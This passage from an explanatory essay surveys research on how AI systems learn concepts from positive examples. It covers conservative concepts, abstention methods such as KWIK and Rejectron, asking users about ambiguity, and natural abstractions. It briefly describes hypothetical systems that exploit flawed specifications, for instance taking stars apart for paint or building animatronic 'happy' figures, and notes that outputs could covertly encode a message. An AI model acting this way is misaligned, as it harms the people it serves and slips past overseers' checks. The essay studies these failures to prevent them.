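where m is the number of examples, g(h) is the probability that a random case falls under the rule, and sz(h) is the rule's complexity, defined as minus the logarithm of its prior. This is the score from before with its sign reversed and two changes: the penalty applies to the logarithm of the size, and its weight is m. Designers who accept the sampling assumption no longer have to choose λ by hand, and breadth costs more as examples accumulate.

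Muggleton also proved, for one family of priors, that the expected error after m examples is at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m. With both positive and negative examples, the limit is (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m. After 100 examples the limits are 11.5% and 10.7%, so losing the negative examples weakens the guarantee only slightly. He tested a program called Progol on animal classes, illegal chess positions and a small English grammar. It needed fewer examples when all were positive than when some were negative in the animal and grammar tasks, but more in the chess task. However, the theorem limits average error over cases from a source the learner already knows, and misclassifying a rare poison adds almost nothing to that average.

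People seem to generalise in much this way. Tenenbaum showed six volunteers dots on a screen, described them as random examples of healthy insulin and cholesterol levels, and asked them to draw a rectangle around the healthy range. Each volunteer did this 216 times. The rectangles extended further past the dots when the dots were widely spread, and less far when there were more of them. A learner that stops at the outermost dots would never go past them, and one that ignores size would go the same distance for two dots as for fifty. The size principle, combined with a reasonable guess about the typical rectangle, closely matched the volunteers' averages. The study covered only six people and two dimensions, but it suggests that people taught by example already choose concepts that are "simple, yet no wider than the examples warrant".

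### When the examples are not random draws

Tenenbaum told his volunteers that the dots were random, but in Yudkowsky's number game the learner proposes the numbers and the teacher only answers yes or no. The learner's choice to ask about 13 doesn't depend on the teacher's rule, so every rule that fits gives the answers the same probability and the factor of 9.5 million disappears. That leaves only the prior, which in the table favours "all odd numbers" over the range by a million to one. Tenenbaum says the size principle doesn't hold when the learner or a random process picks the cases for the teacher to label. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, call the two assumptions strong and weak sampling and describe them as opposite extremes.

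Treating a convenient sample as a random one makes the learner confident for no good reason. Suppose the teacher shows 50 burritos from one shop, all in silver foil, and half of the world's burritos come in some other wrapping. The size principle then favours "silver foil only" over "any wrapping" by 2^50, or about a million billion to one. This error is usually harmless, since rejecting good burritos doesn't make anyone ill. Designers can also penalise size purely as a precaution, without claiming that small rules are more probable, but then they must again choose λ themselves.

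Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the MIRI agenda, called uniform sampling an overly strong assumption and tried to do without it. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, her system learns a probability distribution b over burritos like those it has seen, then makes burritos according to another distribution f, limited to what its equipment can print. She measures how far f departs from b in "bits of unnaturalness", defined as the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio f(x)/b(x) for any burrito x. If f has at most three bits, no burrito is more than eight times as probable under f as under b. For any kind of harm that can't be negative, the expected harm under f is then at most eight times the expected harm under b, even if no one has thought of that harm.

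Taylor acknowledged a drawback of that guarantee. A strict limit could stop the system from acting, because any new way to make burritos will produce ones that the old ways almost never produced. The measure also applies to one burrito at a time, so a thousand burritos that are each nearly natural could together form a very unnatural set, and might even encode a message.

Stuart Armstrong's *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* describes a case in which a biased sample does active harm. Every example burrito contains extra carbon-14 because a burst of cosmic radiation has raised its level in the food supply. By the time the system starts cooking, the level has fallen, so no ordinary burrito matches the examples. If the designers then give the system more options, it can fill burritos with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon and so restore the old proportion of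 carbon-14. Some of the examples had bits of foil in them, so metal isn't ruled out, and the wider set of options scores as less unnatural than the set containing only ordinary burritos. A commenter objected that burritos full of machines would count as very unnatural. The reply was that they would, but that the learned distribution gives them some probability and gives ordinary burritos none. Armstrong called the story contrived. A low fixed limit on unnaturalness would probably still reject the machines, but it would also leave the system unable to cook anything, which is the problem the designers were trying to fix when they added options.

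### A penalty on false positives, and the choice of description

Several people in the Arbital comments thought that Yudkowsky had given a new name to something familiar. Engineers already know how to train a classifier that treats false positives (cases it wrongly accepts) as, say, 100 times worse than false negatives. Adding the usual penalty on complexity seems to produce a simple, cautious classifier. The reply was that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so a proposal has to specify how. The training data may be ambiguous in unknown ways, so the learner has to stay very close to the positive examples.

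The number example supports the reply. All four rules make no mistakes on the seven answers, so multiplying the penalty for a mistake by 100 leaves their total penalty at zero. A heavier penalty makes a difference only if the training data contain negatives on which the rules disagree. Raising the threshold for saying yes, which a commenter on *Ambiguity detection* suggested for image classifiers, also fails if the learner is already certain that every odd number belongs.

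A conservative concept is equivalent to an ordinary classifier trained with a heavy penalty on false positives and with invented negative examples spread evenly over the space of possible cases. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) shows that, if negatives are assumed to be spread this way, minimising false positives amounts to minimising the volume of the region that the rule accepts. For example, if the invented negatives are spread evenly from 1 to 1000, "all odd numbers" accepts half of them and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" accepts fewer than one in a hundred, so the penalty favours the narrower rule.

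"Evenly" has no meaning until someone chooses how to describe the cases. Suppose a poison's dose can range from a billionth of a gram to one gram. On an ordinary scale, a rule that allows up to a millionth of a gram accepts about a millionth of that range, so the learner gains almost nothing by tightening it. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step counts equally, the same rule accepts a third of the range, and the learner gains a great deal by tightening it. So if two learners see the same burritos and use the same λ, but only one uses the logarithmic scale, only that one has much reason to exclude the poison.

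Describing burritos atom by atom is not enough to keep the concept safely narrow. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that, of all the arrangements of atoms closer to a given example burrito than to any other example, the vast majority would be toxic to humans. Taylor noted in the same discussion that a search for burritos with little information in them would, under almost any distribution, turn up small, cold, crystalline ones. A useful measure of narrowness has to treat the differences that matter to an eater as large and the others as small. Taylor and colleagues suggest using a neural network to reduce the examples to their important features, then generating new objects that match on those features. They add that the network may have blind spots and may rate a weird object as a perfect match. The safety of a conservative learner thus depends on a good description of the world,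 much as a learner that prefers simple rules depends on a good language for expressing them.

### Ordinary plans and flagged steps

Yudkowsky wanted the same caution in how the system does its work. A conservative planner prefers plans that resemble the usual ways of getting the result, or plans that people have approved before. To make a burrito, it buys ingredients and cooks them, even if it could build a molecular machine that assembles the burrito directly. In another of his examples, the system watches human players run through a video game and then has to get a box to the far end of a room. The game would allow it to fly, but all the players it watched stayed on the ground, so a conservative plan keeps it on the ground.

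The planner is meant as a backup to other safeguards. Suppose the designers tell a system to paint cars pink with little effect on anything else, but their measure of "effect" is flawed, and the best-scoring plan takes stars apart for material. The planner would avoid that step because nobody has ever made paint that way, even without information about why it is bad. Under the later list of principles, a system shouldn't engineer a special banana if an ordinary one will solve the problem. The same list advises against searching for the least surprising plan of all, since anything extremely ordinary may be strange in other ways.

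Some tasks have no ordinary solution, and for others an unusual solution is better. A molecular machine that makes food, for example, might have fewer side effects than cooking in any kitchen. For these cases, Yudkowsky proposed that the system plan freely, mark each step that departs from normal practice, and show those steps to the user before it acts. The user then has to read only the marked steps, but this helps little if they can't judge what a step such as building a molecular machine will do.

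This caution makes the system less capable. One comment in the Arbital discussion said that the system would be at a significant disadvantage to one without such limits, and that designers might do better to work directly on imitating how people make burritos. Yudkowsky replies on the page that he intends the system to keep its abilities but not to use the unusual ones automatically. That answers the objection for making a burrito. But for a task that people can't do by any familiar method, such as curing a cancer, most of the valuable steps would be unusual, and the user would have to do the work of checking them.

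### Whether the learner could supply the caution itself

Christiano thought this worry of Yudkowsky's less defensible than the others, because he expected a learner in his reward game to be cautious without special work. He also suggested that the system could instead keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and produce the thing most likely to be a burrito, which need not be the most burrito-like thing. Under ten rival definitions, a plain beef burrito that satisfies all ten would beat an extravagant one that scores extremely high on three.

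Yudkowsky doubted that this would always produce caution. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. A system that maximises the probability of "burrito" may move so far from staleness that it makes something fresher than any real burrito has ever been. It would stop only if one of its candidate definitions excluded burritos that are too fresh. He allowed that a learner that could generate a wide enough range of definitions might consider such ones, and that fitting all of them well might amount to conservatism. He thought it might still be easier to build caution directly into systems not far above human ability.

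Christiano's argument also works only if the learner is unsure about the right things. A learner that gives a poisoned burrito a 99% chance of passing has no reason to avoid it, and it will stay that confident if none of its candidate definitions mentions poison. A penalty on the concept's size works even if the learner is confident and has never considered poison. But the penalty depends on how the learner describes burritos, and somebody has to get that description right too.

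Yudkowsky acknowledged that a narrow region may still contain something dangerous, and that a system may find it by searching hard enough for the cheapest or quickest burrito within the region. He wrote that if people rely on conservatism to prevent a disaster, conservatism must have no loopholes, and he did not know whether the idea was simple enough for that. Taylor and colleagues were unsure that "conservative concept" names a natural kind. They suggested defining it as the set of unambiguously positive cases, which would turn the problem into one of detecting ambiguity.

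Yudkowsky also considered having the system treat a case as exceptional if it is the only one in the narrow region with some special property the search was looking for. This check would catch the one burrito in a billion that is both acceptable on paper and astonishingly cheap. He saw a difficulty with this too, because every event the system plans has at least one special property, which is that the system planned it.

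## The view that the system should abstain or ask

A conservative learner answers no when its examples leave a case open, and nobody finds out that the case was open. A system could instead decline to classify the case, which researchers call abstention, or ask the teacher about it. To do either, it must first notice that the examples support more than one plausible idea of what the teacher meant, which Arbital calls inductive ambiguity. In the burrito problem, one such idea excludes poisoned burritos and another doesn't. A system that had considered both could describe a poisoned burrito to the teacher and ask whether it counts before cooking anything.

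### The tank classifier

*The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI paper by Soares (2015), retells a well-known story about a program trained to find tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on its training photographs and on others kept back for testing, but badly on new ones. The photographs of empty woods were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to measure brightness.

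The details of the tank story vary. In Arbital's version, the tanks are in the sun and the empty field is under cloud. Taylor and colleagues describe a US Army network that was supposed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. They and Soares both credit Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), so the story varies even among people who cite the same source. Arbital calls it an old fable, and it is safest to treat it as one. Dietterich's microscope slides are better evidence that such failures happen, because he was describing his own laboratory.

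The fable still shows that a system can ask many questions and learn nothing important. Suppose the network measures brightness from 0 to 100 and, as in Arbital's version, every tank photograph scores at least 70 and every other photograph at most 40. A common way to improve a rule with few questions is to ask about cases near its boundary. The network therefore generates a picture with a brightness of 55, which Arbital imagines as a field of random pixels, and asks whether it belongs with the tanks. The user doesn't know what the question is for and says no. The network tries 62.5, then 66.25, and keeps halving the gap. After the user has said no five times, the network has placed the boundary between 69 and 70.

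The network has now learned the wrong rule very precisely. The rule "contains a tank" also predicts a no for every field of random pixels, so the five answers could not distinguish it from the brightness rule. A single photograph of a tank under cloud would have distinguished them, because the two rules give different answers for it. But the network could choose that photograph for this purpose only if the tank rule were already among its candidate rules.

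### Answering only when every remaining rule agrees

In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh proposed "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, the learner keeps a set of plausible rules and classifies a new case only if they all give it the same label. Otherwise it outputs "don't know", and a person can supply the label.

The four rules for the seven numbers show how this works. Suppose the teacher means "odd numbers from 3 to 19", and the first new case is 9. Two of the rules accept 9 and two reject it, so the learner asks. The teacher says yes, which eliminates the primes rule and the bare list. The two remaining rules both accept 17, so the learner accepts it without asking. They disagree about 23, so the learner asks again. The teacher says no, which leaves only the correct rule. Every question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N rules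 asks at most N − 1 questions. If the correct rule is among those N, the learner never gives a wrong answer.

This guarantee holds even when new cases don't resemble old ones. The numbers can come in any order and from any source, even an opponent who chooses them to cause trouble. A held-out test gives no such guarantee. Taylor and colleagues also considered conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels and can guarantee that the set contains the right one 95% of the time, but they judged such guarantees too weak when a single error could do great harm.

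KWIK's guarantee depends on starting with a short list of possible rules. If the learner starts with all 2^993 rules that fit the teacher's answers, those rules disagree about every number the teacher hasn't mentioned, so the learner has to ask about all 993. Some simple kinds of rule lead to endless questions. Suppose a burrito is acceptable up to some limit on salt, and the learner knows that 4 grams is fine and 7 grams is too much. An opponent can present 5.5 grams, then an amount in whichever half of the gap is still uncertain, and so on forever. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues note in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn in this setting.

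The correct rule also has to be on the list. Suppose the teacher means "all prime numbers", which fits the seven answers but isn't one of the four rules. The learner asks about 23, and the teacher says yes. That eliminates every rule except "all odd numbers", so the learner follows the procedure correctly and accepts 9, which is not prime, without asking. A later version of KWIK allows for some cases where no rule on the list is right, but Taylor and colleagues report that the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. If the number doubled with each feature, 20 features would require about a million questions.

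### Using unlabelled cases from the new conditions

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the endless questions by giving the learner some unlabelled new cases before it decides where to abstain. They call the approach PQ learning, where P is the source of the training examples and Q the source of the new cases. One of their examples is a program trained before 2019 to detect abnormal lung scans and then given scans from patients with COVID-19. Hospitals would have had many of the new scans before anyone labelled them.

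The learner receives n labelled examples from P, n unlabelled cases from Q, and a class of possible rules that includes the correct one. The VC dimension of the class, d, measures how flexible it is, and is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2, because an interval can include either, both or neither of two points, but can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

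Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. It fits an ordinary rule h to the labelled examples.
2. It searches the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with h on as many of the new cases as possible.
3. If the disagreements amount to more than a chosen fraction ε of the new cases, it rejects every case on which the two rules disagree, then looks for another rival on the cases that remain.
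4. When no rival disagrees with h that much, it stops. It classifies the remaining cases with h and abstains on the rejected ones.

If h were the brightness rule and the class also contained the tank rule, the tank rule could be a rival. The algorithm would then abstain on tanks under cloud and on empty woods in the sun, if enough of the new photographs showed either.

An ordinary training program can carry out the search in step 2. The designers give it n + 1 copies of each labelled example, marked with h's answer, and one copy of each remaining new case, marked with the opposite of h's answer. A mistake on one labelled example then adds more errors than the program could avoid by contradicting h on every new case. The program therefore returns a rule that fits all the labelled examples and contradicts h on as many of the new cases as it can.

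The proof that few errors remain relies on the correct rule being a possible rival, since it agrees with h on the labelled examples. If h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the cases still in use, the correct rule would disagree with it on all of those errors, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Needless rejections are also rare. The algorithm never rejects a labelled example, because the rivals agree with h on all of them. It is then unlikely to reject many new cases from the same source, because it builds the rejected region from a limited number of fairly simple rules.

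With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner makes errors on at most a fraction 2ε of future cases from Q, and rejects at most a fraction ε of future cases from P, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Apart from constants and logarithms, both limits are of order √(d/n), which is 0.01, or 1%, for d = 10 and n = 100,000. The full formula gives much higher limits at 95% confidence, about 10% for needless rejections and 20% for errors. A second theorem, which covers only the particular batch of new cases the learner was given, gives limits of about 6% each. The 1% is therefore useful mainly for seeing how the guarantee improves with more data. Halving it takes four times as many examples. When old and new cases come from the same source, the corresponding quantity is d/n, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on the slower square-root rate for every class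 and every pair of sources.

The guarantee limits rejections only for cases like the old ones. If the new cases have nothing in common with the old, the learner may reject them all, which is often the right response. The share of new cases it rejects is at most the share of old cases it rejects plus the statistical distance between the two sources of cases. That distance runs from 0 when the sources are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

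Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters, then prepared two new collections, each half made up of ordinary letters. The rest of the first collection was capitals. For the rest of the second, they took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to a single pixel. Their method trained a second classifier to tell the training letters from the new collection, and abstained on whatever looked clearly new. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without using the new collection, had an error rate of 0.8% on the collection with capitals but 77% on the one with copies, because it could not detect that the same odd letter appeared thousands of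 times. The demonstration was small and the task easy, but it gives a practical reason for wanting the unlabelled cases.

It might seem more natural to abstain on every case whose label the examples don't settle. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that this can mean abstaining on every new case, even if the new cases come from the same source as the old. They instead charge the learner a fixed cost α for each abstention and 1 for each error, and have it minimise the worst total that any rule consistent with the examples could produce. Its expected loss per case is then at most

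α × (distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

Suppose an abstention counts as a tenth of an error, a tenth of the new cases are of a kind absent from training, and the rest are distributed like the training cases. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the limit is 0.01 + 0.0036, or about 0.014. A learner that always answered could lose 0.1 on the unfamiliar cases alone. If all the new cases are distributed like the training cases, the first term disappears.

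### Accepting or rejecting a whole collection

Rejectron is hard to use in practice because its training program must find the best-fitting rule in the class for any set of labels, and nobody knows how to do this quickly even for some very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, require less of the learner. It also receives labelled old examples and unlabelled new cases, but it accepts or rejects the new cases as a whole. If it accepts, it must output a rule that has low error on them. It must accept with high probability if the new cases have the same distribution as the old ones, and it may reject otherwise.

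One of their tests compares the averages of each feature, each feature squared, each product of two features, and so on up to a chosen level of complexity, and rejects the collection if any average differs too much between old and new cases. For the classes they study, matching averages guarantee that a rule's error carries over. Another test checks that the training data leave the labels of only a few new cases undetermined. These methods run reasonably fast for linear rules and decision trees when the old cases follow a standard distribution such as the Gaussian. But Klivans and colleagues proved that any such learner for convex regions needs time exponential in the number of features, far more than ordinary learning needs.

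Rejecting a whole collection can waste many usable cases. If one crate of unfamiliar peppers arrives with a thousand ordinary deliveries, a cook would rather set aside that crate and use the rest. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, found that the early tests could reject a collection over a shift much smaller than the error the designers were willing to accept. They developed tests that tolerate a shift about as large as that error. They also found faster algorithms for abstaining on individual cases, which remove groups of new cases that are almost entirely outliers. These algorithms too rely on the old cases following a standard distribution.

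*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended whole-collection testing to neural networks that predict numbers. For networks with one hidden layer of a standard kind, and well-behaved training data, the running time grows polynomially with the number of features and the accuracy required. It grows much faster for other networks, even for a single unit of the common ReLU type, where one factor in the time is 2 raised to a multiple of 1/ε. If that factor were 2^(1/ε), reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise it from about a thousand to about 10^30.

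The algorithm fits a form of polynomial to the data, so the result doesn't let engineers certify a network they have already trained. The polynomial is guaranteed to do nearly as well as a benchmark set by the best networks of a given type. That benchmark includes the lowest combined error that any one such network could achieve on the old and new data. If no network of that type does well on both, the algorithm can accept the collection and still make large errors.

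### Stopping partway through a task

A system that makes a burrito takes many actions in sequence, and each affects the situation it faces next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to systems that learn by imitating an expert. The learner receives recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment. It also receives recordings from a new environment, but these show only the situations the expert encountered. For example, dashcam footage from an unfamiliar city shows the road but not what the driver did with the steering wheel.

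The SeqRejectron algorithm keeps every policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that matches all the recorded actions. It picks one to follow and a small set of others as validators. The system stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action.

A symmetry argument explains why a few validators are enough. If designers draw 100 policies at random from the same pool, each has at most a 1% chance of departing from the chosen policy before all the others do. So 99 validators will rarely miss a departure by another policy from that pool. Goel and colleagues then use a theorem from game theory to choose validators that also detect departures by the expert's policy, which is not drawn at random.

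For policies without randomness, the chance of stopping in the training environment and the extra cost compared with the expert both shrink in proportion to √(log N/n), apart from smaller factors, where N is the number of policies in the class. The extra cost also scales with the largest possible cost of a whole task. If designers applied Rejectron separately at each step, they would need recordings in proportion to the square of the number of steps, or 10,000 times as many for a 100-step task as for a single step. SeqRejectron avoids that increase by evaluating the sequence as a whole.

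A system that stops with a pan on the stove may leave a problem for whoever takes over. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse what happens if the expert takes over at that point, and limit how much worse the whole task goes, including the expert's part. This is closer to what a user would want from a cook or a self-driving car.

### When the system produces the new cases itself

PQ learning makes no assumption about how the new cases differ from the old, but it makes strong assumptions about the correct rule, which must stay the same and belong to the class. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of cases in both sources, no learner, however much data it has, can guarantee that errors on new cases and needless rejections of old ones will both stay below about 3.5%. The class must also be small enough for the amount of data. A network with millions of adjustable weights generally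 has a d in the millions, and for such a class 100,000 examples give no guarantee.

The learner also needs unlabelled cases from the new conditions, which a hospital with a new kind of scan can reasonably be asked to supply. A task-directed AI, however, creates its own new cases, and may do so by searching for things that its learned rule accepts. Taylor and colleagues warned in 2016 that many statistical guarantees no longer hold once the cases depend on the system's own behaviour.

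Part of the PQ guarantee still holds when the system searches for its own cases. In the batch version, Goldwasser and colleagues let an adversary choose the new cases after seeing the training data, the correct rule and h, and the system's search can do no worse than that adversary. The designers could have the system produce 100,000 candidate burritos, then run Rejectron on all of them before letting it cook. If d = 10 and the correct rule is in the class, the system would keep and misclassify at most about 6% of the 100,000 candidates.

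But 6% of 100,000 is 6,000 burritos, and the system may want to make only one. If it chooses the cheapest of those it kept, the guarantee doesn't prevent that one from being among the 6,000. The system also can't fix the rejected region once and then keep searching, because the new search can find and repeat any remaining mistake. The designers would have to run Rejectron again for each new batch. It might also reject almost everything, because no theorem limits rejections of cases unlike the old ones.

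SeqRejectron handles the effects of the system's own actions up to the first disagreement, because until then the system behaves almost exactly like the expert. However, it uses recordings of the expert working in the new environment, which can't exist for a task that no expert has ever done.

KWIK works just as well when the system searches, because it assumes nothing about where the cases come from. In exchange, it requires a short list of rules that includes the correct one, and nobody knows how to write such a list for a concept like "a burrito that is safe to eat".

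### Asking which rule was meant

All these methods compare rules that fit the same examples, and the system can also use these comparisons to choose questions for the user. When Rejectron finds a rival that disagrees with h about a group of new cases, the system could ask the user to label one of those cases instead of rejecting them all. Active learning, an established branch of machine learning, chooses questions in roughly this way. The learner picks a case whose label will eliminate some of the rules that are still plausible. If each answer eliminates half of them, ten questions are enough to choose among 1,000 rules.

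In Taylor and colleagues' version of the tank story, where the American tanks appear under cloud, an active learner could pick out a photograph of an American tank in the sun and ask the user to label it. The label would show that the brightness rule is wrong. Taylor and colleagues also mention work by Beygelzimer and others in which the learner proposes a rule and asks a person for a counterexample, which in some cases reduces the number of questions exponentially. This would suit the tank problem well, since anyone told the rule "bright pictures contain Soviet tanks" could immediately think of a counterexample. But the person has to understand the rule, and a neural network doesn't normally store its rules in a form that people can read.

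Finding the rival concepts is harder. Arbital suggests having the system generate random instances of the concept it has learned, then testing whether another program can tell them from the real positive examples. If the concept is brightness, the instances might be bright fields of noise, which look nothing like photographs of tanks. The difference would show that the real examples share something the concept leaves out. But the real examples share many things, including trees, and the test doesn't show which of them the teacher cares about.

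Arbital also suggests blocking the concept the system has already learned and training it again, to see whether it can learn a substantially different one. For the tank photographs, the designers could adjust every picture to the same average brightness. A second classifier might then learn to recognise tanks, or the shadows that trees cast on sunny days. Blocking shadows as well might lead to a third rule based on the colour of the sky. Each round produces a real alternative, but the designers can't tell in advance how many rounds it will take to reach the intended rule.

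Stuart Armstrong calls his approach to this problem concept extrapolation. He wants a system to recognise that a concept learned in one setting could extend to a new setting in several ways, and to work out those extensions before it commits to one. In his story of the radioactive burrito, one extension would keep the old level of carbon-14 and another would keep the food ordinary. A user who saw both could easily choose between them.

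A Bayesian learner might detect the ambiguity without a separate search for rivals. It could include a variable for how much light levels matter to the label. The training photographs don't determine that variable, so the learner would automatically be uncertain about a tank in unfamiliar light. Taylor and colleagues say this depends on having the right variables, which they consider quite difficult in practice. They also note that ordinary neural networks are notoriously overconfident, so a network's confidence score is a poor guide to when it should ask.

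### Which questions come first

Even a system that found every ambiguity could be useless if it asked about them in the wrong order. Soares considers a system that learns what people value from labelled examples of happy people and of people suffering. The simplest rule that fits the examples may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a system that learned this rule might build animatronic figures that proclaim happiness. The designers could easily leave such figures out of the negative examples because it would seem obvious that they don't count. So the system needs to ask whether having a brain matters.

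Soares imagines the system asking about wind patterns in the first week and differences in elevation in the second, and reaching the question about brains long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than whether someone is standing on a mountain. But the training data don't contain that information, because all the people in the examples had brains, just as all five burritos were free of poison.

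Asking about every property can take a long time, even for a burrito. Suppose 1,000 properties never varied among the examples, and the user is willing to answer 20 questions a day. The full list takes 50 days, and if the order is random, the question about poison comes up around day 25 on average. If some properties matter only in combination, there are far more questions to ask.

To order its questions sensibly, the system needs some idea of what people are likely to care about, which is close to what it was trying to learn. But it needs to know less to rank the questions than to answer them. A system that can't decide whether poison matters may still be able to tell that poison is more likely to matter than the make of the plate. If it ranks poison among the first 20 questions, the user deals with it on the first day.

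Soares suggests two sources for such a ranking. One is research on how people learn concepts from a few examples, including work by Tenenbaum and colleagues. The other is a model of the operator. A system that understands people well may already have enough information to predict that they care more about brains than breezes. He thinks the difficulty would be designing the system to use that information in exactly the right way.

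A commenter on Arbital's page made a similar argument. A moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say when shown two possible classifications of an unfamiliar picture, so the difficulty seemed to be getting the system to act on that prediction and ask. The reply was that a system may also have to learn from examples what a "user" is and what the user "wants", and those examples are also ambiguous. The commenter agreed that earlier, easier inferences could guide later, harder ones. The designers would then have to think hard about how confident they were in the earliest inferences, which the system would have to make without that guidance.

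## The view that capable learners will find the intended concept

Judges, narrow boundaries and questions to the user are precautions against a learner that picks the wrong rule, but many researchers expect a capable enough learner to mostly pick the right one. Christiano reported this optimism in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, drawing on seven years of conversations with people in machine learning. They hoped for a system that honestly reports what it believes, including on questions no human could have answered for it. He added that many alignment researchers are very sceptical of the whole idea. He thought it was too early to call the problem hard, and first wanted to find the simplest case in which the hope fails.

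This hope depends on the intended rule being a natural one for the system to learn. The three main arguments that it is concern the world, what a model has learned before it is trained on examples of the concept, and what a good predictor can work out about the teacher.

### Concepts that summarise what matters at a distance

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the argument about the world in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He starts with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. It would predict the trees perfectly, but nobody could point to the part of it that represents "tree". In many trained neural networks, by contrast, a single neuron or a simple combination of a few responds to trees, and this happens across a range of architectures and datasets.

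Wentworth argues that most facts about a tree make no difference far away. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk affects the air around it, but random motion in the air soon swamps the effect. An observer across the valley can still tell that a tree is there, and roughly how big it is. A predictor with limited capacity does well to keep the information that survives the distance and drop the rest. The world determines what survives, so different predictors should keep much the same information. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about an object that is relevant far away, and if it doesn't depend much on which distance counts as far away. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of learner converge on such concepts, and that people use them too.

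Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a version of this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Under the first condition, Λ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing X₁, so under the second condition either observation alone is almost enough to work out Λ. For example, the temperature of a gas meets both conditions when X₁ and X₂ are observations of two well-separated portions of the gas. Either portion reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion provide no further information about those in the other.

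If Alice's variable meets both conditions, Bob's variable determines it (approximately, if ε is above zero) whenever his also accounts for everything the two observations share. This is because anything that both observations reveal is something they share, so Bob's variable has to include it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that Alice has this guarantee only if her variable is a natural latent.

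The theorem offers some reassurance that a model will represent poison in a burrito. Suppose a learner observes two bites from opposite ends. If botulinum toxin is mixed evenly through the beans, a sufficiently detailed analysis of either bite would detect it, so any model that accounts for everything the bites share must include the toxin, even if nobody labelled a poisoned burrito. But if the toxin is a single drop at one end, it can't be detected in the other bite, and the guarantee doesn't apply. If the learner observes only two photographs, neither shows the toxin, and a model can account for everything in them without it.

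A model can also include the information without having a usable concept. Bob can use the complete molecular state of one bite as his variable, a case Wentworth and Lorell rely on in their proof. Bob's model then determines whether the burrito is poisoned only in the way that the forest simulation determines where the trees are. Getting from there to a neuron that responds to poison requires Wentworth's earlier claim that real systems lack the capacity to work at that level of detail, which is a claim about actual networks. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observations.

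### How much models agree

Wentworth and Lorell think practice is ahead of theory here. They describe convergence of concepts, among people and among AI systems, as the default outcome "to at least a large extent". Part of their evidence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

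Huh and colleagues gave 78 vision models the same photographs and checked which photographs each model treated as most similar. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed with one another more than the weak ones did. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they took the images that the vision model placed nearest to it, and counted how many of those images' captions the language model also placed nearest to the first image's caption. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

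"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes for the growing similarity between different models' representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. All three effects should strengthen as models grow, so the finding appeals to people who expect more capable models to learn the intended concept.

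The highest agreement between vision and language models was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, the score expected by chance is 10/1023, or about 0.01. So the models shared about 1.6 neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

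Later work has disputed what kind of agreement this is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider models score higher by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and measuring how much higher the true pairing scored than the shuffled ones. One of the scores they tested, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities among items at once. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. For scores based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items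 are close to each other, but not on how close those items are.

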